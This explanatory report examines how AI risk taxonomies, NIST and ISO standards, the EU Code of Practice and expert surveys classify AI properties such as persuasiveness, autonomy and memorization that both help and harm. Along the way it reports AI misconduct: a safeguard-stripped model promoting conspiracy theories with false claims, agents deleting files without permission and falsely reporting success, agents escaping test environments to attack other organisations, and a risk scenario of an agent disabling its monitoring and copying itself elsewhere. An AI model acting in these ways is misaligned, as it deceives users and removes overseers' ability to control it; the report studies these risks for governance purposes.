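# How AI risk taxonomies treat properties that are both beneficial and hazardous

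## What makes an AI property both a benefit and a hazard

An AI risk taxonomy is a system that researchers, companies or regulators use to sort the risks of artificial intelligence into categories. Many categories name unwanted things, such as fraud or discrimination, but some name features that people pay for. The autonomy of an AI agent, meaning how far it acts without human direction or approval, saves its user work but also removes a human check. Memorization, the storing of specific training data in a model's weights (its learned parameters), lets the model recall facts but also leak private or copyrighted text. A dual property is one that, like these, produces both benefit and harm. Taxonomies, company safety frameworks, scoring systems and laws classify dual properties in different ways.

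Persuasiveness is an AI property whose good and bad effects researchers have measured side by side. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, then discussed it in text with a large language model instructed to argue either against the theory or for it. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards trained away. On a scale from 0 to 100, average belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The difference in size between these two effects was not statistically significant. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, lowered belief by 12.9 points and raised it by 11.9.

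The benefit and the hazard seem to come from the same ability to produce many relevant claims quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), limiting the AI's throughput reduced its persuasiveness to human levels, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted which human persuaders did better. But claims can be checkable and still be false, as about a quarter of the substantive claims were when GPT-4o without safeguards argued for a conspiracy theory, and people had little means of telling during the conversation. Making a model worse at presenting evidence would probably make it worse at correcting false beliefs as well as at deceiving people.

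The two effects differed in some respects. When the model argued against a theory, 16% of participants shifted their views by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. Arguing against a theory also had far more influence on what people said they would post on social media. The participants had no settled view, so the results do not carry over directly to committed believers or skeptics.

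### Properties, hazards and harms

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. By this definition, persuasiveness is a hazard even in a model that never misleads anyone, just as a kitchen knife is a hazard even in a drawer. The size of the risk depends on who talks to the model and about what.

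Whether a property counts as a hazard also depends on the definition of harm. The guide limits harm to injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. By that definition, a person who is persuaded that chemtrails are real has not yet been harmed, but someone who then refuses a vaccine and falls ill has. If the definition also includes damage to society or democratic institutions, the false belief is much closer to the harm, and persuasion can appear on a list of risks that would otherwise omit it.

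The word "property" can also cover three things that are distinct in the conspiracy experiments and listed separately in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A capability is what a model can do when someone asks it to, or when it tries. GPT-4o had the capability to promote conspiracy theories, and it tried to in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. A propensity is what a model tends to do when it is free to do otherwise. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, followed such instructions in only 21.4% of conversations. It mostly argued against the conspiracy theories instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. This result shows a different propensity, but it doesn't show how well GPT-5.2 could promote conspiracy theories if someone trained its reluctance away.

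An affordance is what the deployment lets a model do, through its tools, permissions, users and degree of oversight. Costello and colleagues changed one permission in their third experiment. Earlier prompts had allowed the model to lie; the new one told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, belief in it rose by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 under the earlier prompts. When it argued against one, belief fell by 11.0 points, compared with 12.9 before, a difference that was not statistically significant. So an instruction can suppress much of the harmful use of a dual property and keep most of the beneficial use. The model could still mislead, though, by arranging true statements to suggest a false conclusion.

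Costello and colleagues describe persuasive capacity as "fundamentally dual-use", which is a loose use of the term. In export control, dual-use goods, software and technology are those with both civilian and military applications, and governments list them so that they can license their sale abroad. An AI property can be both beneficial and hazardous without having a military application, and it can do harm when nobody intends any. For example, an autonomous agent may delete the wrong files while trying to help. Such a property also comes in degrees and is part of a model with many other properties, so officials cannot block its export separately.

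### Two official meanings of risk

The engineering definition of risk covers only harm. European legislators adopted it almost word for word in *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act. Under this definition, benefit plays no part in estimating a risk. In ISO/IEC's guide, people consider benefit afterwards, when they decide how much risk is tolerable. Their considerations include the demands a product has to meet, its suitability for its purpose and its cost-effectiveness. A standards committee could therefore accept a risk of injury in a chainsaw but reject the same risk in a toy.

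ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and an effect may be positive, negative or both. Safety bodies can use this definition too, since the EU's railway agency reproduces it in ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry under safety culture. Instead of "hazard", the standard uses the neutral term "risk source", which suits a property that can both help and harm. Persuasiveness, for example, is a single risk source with uncertain consequences, some of them welcome. The 2018 wording may change, since ISO's *Risk management* project page lists a third edition at the committee-draft stage.

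Even the wider meaning of risk does not weigh benefits against harms. ISO defines an effect as a deviation from the expected, so a positive risk is a chance of doing better than expected, and even a large benefit does not qualify if everyone already expects it. What counts as a risk also depends on someone's objectives. For a company that cares only about sales, a chatbot deceiving a customer is a negative risk only if the deception threatens sales.

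The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "risk" in both senses in its voluntary guidance, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists as under revision. The guidance first defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and adds, following ISO 31000, that impacts "can be positive, negative, or both". The next sentence, on negative impacts, defines risk as a function of the magnitude of harm and its likelihood. Later NIST writes of "negative risk" and "residual negative risk", where "negative" would be redundant if risk always meant harm. But it also tells organizations to map "risks and benefits", which makes sense only if "risks" means possible harms.

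The choice of meaning affects what an organization does at each stage of the framework. In NIST's Map stage, the organization documents potential benefits and costs, and estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, beneficial or harmful. In Measure, it has to show that the system is safe, which means that the residual negative risk stays within the organization's risk tolerance. Benefits affect this test only through the tolerance, which NIST defines as readiness to bear risk in order to achieve objectives and leaves each organization to set. Benefits count directly again in Manage, where the organization decides whether the system achieves its purposes and whether to go ahead.

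In an appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software, NIST notes that "some AI system features that present risks also can be beneficial". Its example is pre-trained models, which can advance research and improve accuracy but can also increase statistical uncertainty and make bias harder to manage. For such features, the appendix refers organizations to the contextual factors they identify in the Map function, but it gives no rule for weighing the benefits against the risks.

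### Three methods

A benefit and harm ledger is one way to handle a property that is both beneficial and hazardous. It lists the benefits and harms side by side so that they can be compared. For a persuasive model, the entries might include false beliefs corrected, patients persuaded to finish treatment, voters misled and pensioners defrauded. This method lets an assessor include every effect, good or bad. But the entries are hard to compare because they have no common unit and the people who gain are often not the people who lose. NIST acknowledges that methods for informing such tradeoffs are still being developed and debated. An assessor can list every entry accurately and still not reach a total, in which case the decision rests on judgment that the ledger does not record.

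A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a framework requires safeguards or a halt. Its practical advantage over the ledger is that a company can test what a model is able to do before release, when nobody yet knows how people will use it. A threshold can also be set on risk itself. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which adapts NIST's guidance to large models, advises developers to set risk-tolerance thresholds. It cites as an example the rule in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) that development and deployment should stop safely when catastrophic risks are present or severe harms are occurring. A capability threshold applies earlier in the path to harm and treats ability as a stand-in for danger. This may cause few problems for skills with few innocent uses, but for a dual property,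 the same test result is evidence of both more danger and more usefulness.

The remaining method is a context-dependent score, a rating that changes with the deployment as well as with the model or flaw under review. The AI Act works partly in this way. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the rules get stricter as the risk of the application rises, and lists customer service chatbots among the applications that face few or no requirements. A highly persuasive model could therefore face light rules when answering questions about parcel deliveries and heavier ones in another job. Scoring by context fits the experimental evidence, in which one sentence in a prompt changed GPT-4o's harmful effect by more than half. But NIST observes that developers often do not know how others will use their system, so they may lack the information this score requires. A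 context-dependent score can also still measure only harm and leave out benefit.

### An invented example

The methods can disagree, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model has persuasiveness *x*, and 0.1% of its conversations are malicious. A benign conversation yields a benefit of *x*, and a malicious one does harm of 2,000*x*, in the same units. Averaged over all conversations, the benefit is 0.999*x* and the harm is 0.001 × 2,000*x*, or 2*x*. The net value is −1.001*x*, which is negative at every level of persuasiveness above zero.

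If a safeguard blocks 90% of malicious conversations and mistakenly blocks 5% of benign ones, and a blocked conversation produces no benefit and no harm, the benefit falls to about 0.949*x* and the harm to 0.2*x*. The net is then positive at every level of persuasiveness. The other two rows of the table repeat the calculation for harm that grows with the square of persuasiveness.

| Harm of a malicious conversation | Safeguard | Average net value per conversation | Where it is positive |
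|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000*x* | none | 0.999*x* − 2*x* | nowhere |
| 2,000*x* | blocks 90% of malicious, 5% of benign | 0.949*x* − 0.2*x* | every *x* above zero |
| 2,000*x*² | none | 0.999*x* − 2*x*² | below about *x* = 0.5 |
| 2,000*x*² | blocks 90% of malicious, 5% of benign | 0.949*x* − 0.2*x*² | below about *x* = 4.7 |

When benefit and harm grow in proportion, no cutoff on *x* is right, because making the model more persuasive only increases the size of a deployment's net benefit or net harm. Whether the net effect is good or bad depends on the share of malicious conversations and the quality of the safeguard. Without any safeguard, the break-even point is one malicious conversation in 2,001, so the same model that does net harm among the general public would do net good among users with one malicious conversation in 10,000. For the model to break even among the general public, with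 the same rate of mistaken blocking, the safeguard would have to stop about 53% of malicious conversations.

A cutoff makes sense when harm grows faster than benefit. That could happen if a mildly persuasive model can talk someone into a bad purchase and a very persuasive one can talk them out of their savings. Even then, the right cutoff depends on the safeguard as well as the model. Here the safeguard raises it from about 0.5 to about 4.7. A company that set its cutoff before building the safeguard would therefore hold back models that do more good than harm. It could set the cutoff afterwards instead, but would have to lower it if attackers learned to get around the safeguard.

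A ledger gives the right answer in all four rows, but only because the example supplies figures that no real assessor has. The least certain are the number of malicious conversations and the harm each one does. Adding up benefits and harms also means accepting that a benefit to one person can cancel a harm to another, which many people would reject if the harm were a death. The calculation also counts malicious users as harmless once the safeguard blocks them. If a blocked user goes to another model, the safeguard has prevented less harm than calculated. This last problem concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already possible without it.

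### Four questions for any scheme

Four questions help to judge how a taxonomy, framework, law or scoring system treats a dual property.

1. Does it keep the property apart from its harmful use? Barrett and colleagues list as a harm factor the "capability to manipulate or deceive humans in harmful ways", which names the harmful use. An entry that read "persuasiveness" would name the property and take in the useful conversations too.
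2. Where, if anywhere, does it count benefit? Benefit may enter the rating itself, the choice of a tolerable level, or the final decision to release. It may also enter nowhere, as in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that records only risks.
3. Does the rating change with context and safeguards? In the invented example a rating based on *x* alone would be the same with the safeguard and without it, although the safeguard turns net harm into net good.
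4. Does it treat similar properties alike? If autonomy and persuasiveness both help most users and endanger some people, a framework that restricts one and omits the other needs a reason, such as a difference in how severe the harm is or how well safeguards work.

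## The MIT AI Risk Repository: a catalogue that records only risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of AI risks taken from existing taxonomies. Researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and several other institutions released it in August 2024, after finding that these taxonomies conflicted and often used one term, such as "privacy", for different things. The first version had 777 risks from 43 documents (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). The fourth version has over 1,700 risks (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). The project's website gives the number of source documents as 74 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*).

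### Building the catalogue

The team searched academic databases and selected documents using rules fixed in advance. It then asked their authors for suggestions and followed citations to earlier and later works. The researchers copied out the risks from each document, with quotations and page numbers, and coded each risk as its source presented it. The contents therefore depend on what risk taxonomists chose to write about. The British government's 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI covers what the systems can do as well as their risks, but the database records only the risks.

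The researchers started with an existing classification that fitted reasonably well and repeatedly revised its categories until every risk in the database had a place. They ended up with two taxonomies because some sources sorted risks by cause and others by the kind of hazard or harm. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each has an "other" option for unclear cases. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, divided into 24 subdomains.

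Sorting AI risks by type of harm was already common. A 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues lists 21 risks from language models under headings such as malicious uses, and MIT's database now includes them.

### Three properties in the subdomains

Persuasion, AI autonomy and memorization appear in the domain taxonomy, but none has its own subdomain. The shares in this table come from the 2025 edition of the paper by Slattery and colleagues, which covered 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

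| Property | Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | 6% | 51% |
| Persuasion | 4.2 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | 5% | 40% |
| Persuasion and AI autonomy | 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 4% | 25% |
| AI autonomy | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 3% | 33% |
| Memorization | 2.1 Compromise of privacy | 5% | 59% |

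The numbering follows the website. The paper numbers fraud 4.3 and cyberattacks 4.2.

Subdomain 4.1 covers campaigns that aim "to manipulate political processes, public opinion and behavior", and 4.2 covers the "targeted manipulation of beliefs or behavior" for personal gain. Both definitions describe people misusing AI systems. Subdomain 7.2 instead covers capabilities of AI systems that "increase their potential to cause mass harm", and lists "persuasion and manipulation" alongside weapons development and cyber-offense. Manipulation also appears in 5.1, on overreliance, and in 7.1, on AI systems that pursue their own goals.

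Individual entries on persuasion mostly describe misuse. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes the database, has a page titled *Large-Scale Persuasion and Harmful Manipulation Risks* for an entry filed under 4.1. Despite the title, the text is about deepfakes, fake news and the targeting of misleading information. Another entry, which PromptRiskDB lists under fraud, is about criminals who use generative AI to produce content that is "persuasive and tailored to a targeted individual". In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o also tailored persuasive content to individuals, including when it argued them out of conspiracy theories. A third entry, on PromptRiskDB's page *Facilitating fraud, scam and targeted manipulation*, comes from the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. It covers the risk that language models could make crimes more effective, and its causal codes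 are human, intentional and post-deployment.

AI autonomy is harder to find, since the definition of 7.2 doesn't use the word. It lists "self-proliferation", the ability of a system to spread copies of itself, and "AI development". A system might do both without human direction. Subdomain 5.2 covers "humans delegating key decisions to AI systems" and AI decisions that reduce human control. The "autonomy" in its title is human autonomy, and AI autonomy is one possible cause of its loss. People also buy AI agents so that they can delegate to them.

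Some of the frameworks behind the entries come closer to identifying a property as both beneficial and hazardous. The MIT AI Risk Initiative added nine frameworks in December 2025, including one by Tang and colleagues on AI agents that do scientific research. Tang and colleagues treat the ability to "autonomously conduct experiments and make new discoveries" as a source of risk, and that ability is also the reason to build such agents. Another of the nine, by Anwar and colleagues, includes "dual-use capabilities for malicious use" among the challenges of making language models safe.

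Subdomain 2.1 covers AI systems that "memorize and leak sensitive personal data". This wording includes memorization only when it leads to harm, so a model that memorizes the periodic table and recites it correctly is outside the definition. A survey by Wang and colleagues, also new in December 2025, classes privacy leakage as an inherent risk of language models, separate from malicious use. The definition of 2.1 also mentions the loss of confidential intellectual property, but copyright is governed by separate law. The subdomain closest to copyright is 6.3, which concerns the devaluation of human effort when AI reproduces creative work.

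Only subdomain 7.2 groups risks by what a system is able to do. PromptRiskDB lists 76 entries there, and their most common timing code is "other". For its 74 entries under 4.1 and 66 under fraud, the most common code is post-deployment. This is probably because a fraud happens at a particular time, while an ability can exist for years before anyone misuses it, if anyone does.

The next category, 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", is the opposite of 7.2 and holds 9% of the risks in the 2025 edition. A developer who makes a model more competent may reduce the risks in 7.3 and increase those in 7.2. Category 7.3 is the closest the taxonomy comes to recording that capability is useful, but it lists only the failures of systems that lack it.

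The repository has no field for benefits. The search tool on the 2024 website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks from Artificial Intelligence?*, returned an identifier, a category and subcategory, a description, the three causal codes, and the domain and subdomain. The word "benefits" appears in two subdomain definitions, but as something people miss out on. Subdomain 1.3 covers AI working less well for some groups, which reduces their benefits, and subdomain 6.1 covers a few powerful owners taking too large a share of the benefits.

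### Can a catalogue leave benefits out?

This design is defensible because people consult a catalogue of risks to find ones they might have overlooked, and for that purpose it should be as complete as possible. The average source document mentioned only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none mentioned all of them, so a company that relied on a single framework would probably miss a lot. If the compilers had dropped every risk they thought some benefit outweighed, they would have made that decision for all users, even though a hospital and an advertising agency would weigh the risks and benefits of the same persuasive model very differently.

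The order also matches common practice in risk management. AIGI (2025), a report on risk tiers from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, tells risk managers in a section heading to consider benefits "once potential harms are understood". ISO/IEC's guide follows the same order.

The defence depends on someone later considering the benefits, and MIT's resources do not include that step. The MIT AI Risk Initiative directs users to the repository to find out which risks exist, and to a separate page of expert ratings to find out which matter most. It also has databases of incidents, mitigations and governance documents, but none of benefits. A user who goes through all of them can identify, rank and mitigate the risks of persuasive AI without considering its benefits.

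This becomes a problem when people use the entries to set priorities, as MIT encourages. Slattery and colleagues list prioritization as one use of the taxonomy, for example in combination with expert ratings. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* presents a tool that companies can use to assess their exposure against the taxonomy. Counting entries would be a poor way to set priorities or assess exposure, because the number of entries reflects how often authors discuss a risk and how finely they divide it.

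Counting incidents is better, but it leaves out the uses that went well. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, uses an automated method to classify its incidents by MIT's subdomains. Counts of these incidents show that harm occurred, but a popular tool can cause more incidents than an obscure one even if it is safer per use.

Ranking by harm alone also leads to the wrong remedy for a dual property. In the invented example, total harm is lowest when persuasiveness is zero, even in the case where every increase does more good than harm. Someone who looked only at harm would therefore choose the least persuasive model available and consider a safeguard that blocks malicious conversations second best, although the safeguard preserves most of the benefit.

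### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, based on MIT's 24 subdomains. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. Except in a final question on their top concerns, the experts rated only risks within their own expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

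For each risk, the experts distributed 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts did this for a "business as usual" scenario and again for one with pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations. They also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were to each risk, and judged who was responsible for addressing it.

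Dangerous capabilities (7.2) ranked at the top, with a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with competitive dynamics and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual (95% confidence interval: 16.9% to 26.4%) and a 12% chance with mitigations.

The paper gives mean severity scores only for the five highest-rated risks and plots the rest. Disinformation and influence (4.1), fraud and targeted manipulation (4.2) and loss of human agency (5.2) are outside the top five, so none scored above 3.44, the mean for false or misleading information, which ranked fifth. The experts still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with mitigations in place. When all the experts chose up to three top concerns from the full list, 22.1% picked 4.1, slightly more than the 21.6% who picked 7.2.

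These results can't be used to rate persuasion or AI autonomy. An expert who gave 7.2 a high score may have been thinking of bioweapons, and the experts' published comments on 7.2 mention weapons and cyberattacks more than persuasion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the groupings may have hidden important distinctions within each category. They also say that 7.2 overlaps with the weapons and cyberattacks category, since an AI system that helps make a bioweapon could belong in both.

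The researchers did not ask about benefits. According to MIT FutureTech, which published the survey data, the question was "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from the risk. The lowest level on the scale runs from no harm to minor harm, so an expert who believed that persuasive AI would correct far more false beliefs than it spread had no way to record the corrections. The researchers instructed experts to use the highest severity level if a risk involved several types of harm.

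Some of the experts objected to this. One, commenting on inequality and unemployment, called the question "severely flawed" because the harm would count even if AI were good for society overall. The expert gave the example of a million software engineers on $100,000 a year who lose a year's work. Their lost pay would reach the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe, regardless of what everyone else gained. Another asked whether harm meant an absolute amount or a comparison with what would have happened without AI (marginal risk). A third, discussing who was responsible for discrimination, compared developers to knife makers and argued that makers held responsible for knife crime would end up selling blunt knives.

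Saeri and colleagues say that they ranked risks by "perceived danger, not on a cost-benefit analysis", and that they did not examine the side effects of mitigations. When a property is both beneficial and hazardous, the most important side effect is often the loss of its benefit. They still conclude that many risk-governance frameworks, including the dam-safety guidelines they cite, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable.

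At the catastrophic level, that conclusion is hard to dispute if the probabilities are about right, because few benefits could justify a one-in-ten chance of a million deaths. But the probabilities may well be too high. The paper notes that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Leaving out benefits matters more at lower levels of harm. "Substantial" harm starts at one death or $1 million in losses anywhere in the world over five years, and almost any widely used technology would reach that threshold.

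The results have also reached people who are unlikely to read these qualifications. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported them as a ranking, with dangerous capabilities on the list. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's own summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that risks of this size require "substantial mitigations". For persuasion, that could mean either a less persuasive model or better safeguards around a persuasive one, and the ratings provide no basis for choosing between them.

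### A taxonomy from Reddit posts

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built the taxonomy in *Move Fast and Mend Things* from Reddit posts rather than expert documents. They collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to select about 575,000 that appeared to describe AI harms. The model then extracted short concepts from these posts, merged similar ones, and organized the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. In a sample that two researchers checked by hand, about 30% of the selected posts were not about AI harms. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the general public.

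Two of the researchers compared the result with MIT's 24 subdomains. The Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13, partly covered 8, including 7.2, and missed 3, including AI welfare and power centralization. Posts on the missing or partly covered subjects existed but were too few to form categories. Their scarcity is weak evidence about how dangerous the capabilities in 7.2 are, since people post mainly about what has happened to them, and few have encountered a self-replicating AI system.

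Ordinary users mostly complain that AI doesn't work properly. General frustration was the most common label, on 45% of the posts, followed by hallucinations and other errors (16%) and psychological distress (14%). A post could have several labels.

The posts that mention the three properties describe them differently from MIT's definitions. On AI autonomy, users report agents that act without permission or can't be stopped in time. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their home directory. Others describe agents that reported success when nothing had worked. These users are concerned about whether they can tell what an agent has done, and MIT's 5.2, which emphasizes disempowerment, does not capture that concern well.

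The privacy posts fall into four subcategories: leaks of personal information, leaks of business secrets, training on people's data without consent, and surveillance. Many users fear that a company will expose what they typed into a chatbot, and memorization is only one way that could happen. Persuasion has no category and appears only through particular uses, such as political disinformation and financial scams. Posts probably undercount it, because people misled by a chatbot do not know there is anything to report.

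The Reddit taxonomy has no field for benefits either, but several of its harms involve the loss of a benefit. Users describe grief when a company discontinues an AI companion or changes its personality, and disruption when a service goes down. Another subcategory, "False-Positive Content Moderation and Over-Censorship", covers platforms blocking legitimate content by mistake. MIT's taxonomy has no subdomain for this, although mistaken blocking is one of the main drawbacks of safeguards on properties that are both beneficial and hazardous.

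## The EU Code of Practice: capabilities, propensities and affordances listed apart

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), has one list of model properties that could lead to large-scale harm and a separate list of the risks themselves. MIT's repository has no such list of properties.

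The chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, in practice the developers of the most advanced models. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale.

Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks whether or not they sign the Code. Companies that sign commit to doing this as the chapter describes, and the others must show compliance by other means. Signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. An official EU standard would give companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance, but the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps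 up to date.

### Enforcement and amendment

The Commission has had the power to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

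In July 2026, a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It did not change the definitions of "AI system" or "risk" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

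The first formal investigations may concern autonomous agents. In summer 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

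The Act may not cover these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such cases. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports that reading, since its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development, but it can't extend the scope of the law.

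### Three lists of sources

An appendix to the chapter lists potential sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources. A few of the capabilities are obviously dangerous, such as those for offensive cyber operations and chemical or biological weapons. Others are ordinary selling points, such as learning new tasks, planning far ahead, and processing images and audio.

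The propensities are nearly all faults, such as misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias, "lawlessness", and a tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact). Properties that are both beneficial and hazardous are therefore mostly in the lists of capabilities and affordances. The affordances and other sources of risk describe the conditions in which a model operates, such as how the company releases it, how many people use it, and how easily an attacker could remove its safeguards.

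| Property | Capabilities | Propensities | Affordances and other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI autonomy | "capabilities to operate autonomously" | not named | "degree of model autonomy", as an example of the level of human oversight |
| Persuasion | "capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" | tendency to use capabilities harmfully, with manipulation and deception as examples | not named |
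| Tool use | "capabilities to use tools", including operating a computer | not named | access to tools, including other AI models |
| Memorization | not named | not named | not named |

AI autonomy and tool use each appear twice because a model's ability to do something differs from its permission to do it. The same model might work overnight without supervision at one company and need a person's approval for every action at another. Its capability to operate autonomously is the same at both companies, but its degree of autonomy is higher at the first. Retraining the model could reduce the capability for every customer, whereas an approval step reduces the risk only where someone adds one and leaves the benefit intact elsewhere.

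This separation is hard to apply because the company that trains a model often does not control how others deploy it. The Code covers models, not the AI systems that people build with them, but providers that follow it must also consider the surrounding software as far as they can reasonably foresee it. According to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for systems that a provider builds on its own model, so the same regulator now oversees both the model and the system.

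The capability entry on persuasion covers both factual argument and deception. The corresponding propensity entry lists only manipulation and deception as examples of harmful use. So a model that changes people's minds with accurate evidence has the listed capability but not the listed propensity.

Memorization is missing from all three lists. The lists are not exhaustive, so a company could add it. The appendix includes privacy among its examples of risks to consider, and the Code covers copyright in a separate chapter.

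The appendix lists capabilities without mentioning that any of them are useful. But one of the chapter's recitals (introductory statements that guide its interpretation) encourages companies to develop methods that address risks "while maintaining beneficial capabilities", such as by reducing biosecurity risks without unduly weakening a model's value for biomedicine. The recital also acknowledges that such methods take more effort and innovation than less targeted ones.

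### How a source differs from a risk

The Code defines a systemic risk source as a factor that could lead to systemic risk, alone or together with other factors. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis et al., 2024) had already catalogued risk sources, along with measures for managing risk, for the bodies that write standards for general-purpose AI. Its categories are meant as a search aid, not a taxonomy, because some categories overlap and some entries belong in several.

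A source of risk needs different treatment from a risk because it has no single probability or severity of harm. Autonomous operation, for example, can contribute to an agent deleting a company's files, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. Each outcome has its own probability and severity, which together make up the risk and depend on what else is present. A cyberattack might also require technical skill, internet access and a lack of supervision.

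*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of the academic literature, also documents systemic risks separately from their sources. It sorts the risks into 13 categories and does not assess how plausible any of them are.

The Code's term "source", like ISO's "risk source", does not imply that a dual property does more harm than good. The list is still one-sided, because the Code does not also list the benefits that come from the same sources.

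### Autonomous operation, from source to decision

Suppose a company that has signed the Code has trained a model that can manage a customer's servers for days without help. Before release, the company has to identify the model's systemic risks, analyze them and decide whether they are acceptable.

The company identifies risks without considering benefits. It lists possible risks and examines their sources, including autonomous operation. It must also assess four specified risks, whether or not they are on its list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its own framework a few months before the Code, and Google DeepMind added it to its own soon after. Autonomous operation is not a specified risk, but it can contribute to loss of control, which the Code describes as people losing the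 ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

The company then writes scenarios in which each risk might occur. In one, a customer tells the agent to keep a service running no matter what. The agent disables the monitoring software that would have shut it down and copies itself to another server. Such a scenario describes a path to harm, so it leaves out the customers whose servers stay online without incident.

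To analyze a risk, the company tests the model and gathers outside information, such as what competing models can do. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires the tests to cover capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, whichever are relevant to the risk. The company might test whether the agent can disable monitoring, whether it does so without being told to, and whether the permissions that customers usually grant would let it succeed. It then uses the results to estimate the probability and severity of harm. Because the Act defines risk by these two factors, a benefit cannot reduce the estimate.

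For each of the four specified risks, the company must also define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, and it may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The Code leaves the details to each company. In a hypothetical example for loss of control, a model might reach a tier when it succeeds in half of a set of tests that involve disabling monitoring and continuing to run elsewhere. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework with example wording and blank sections for companies to complete.

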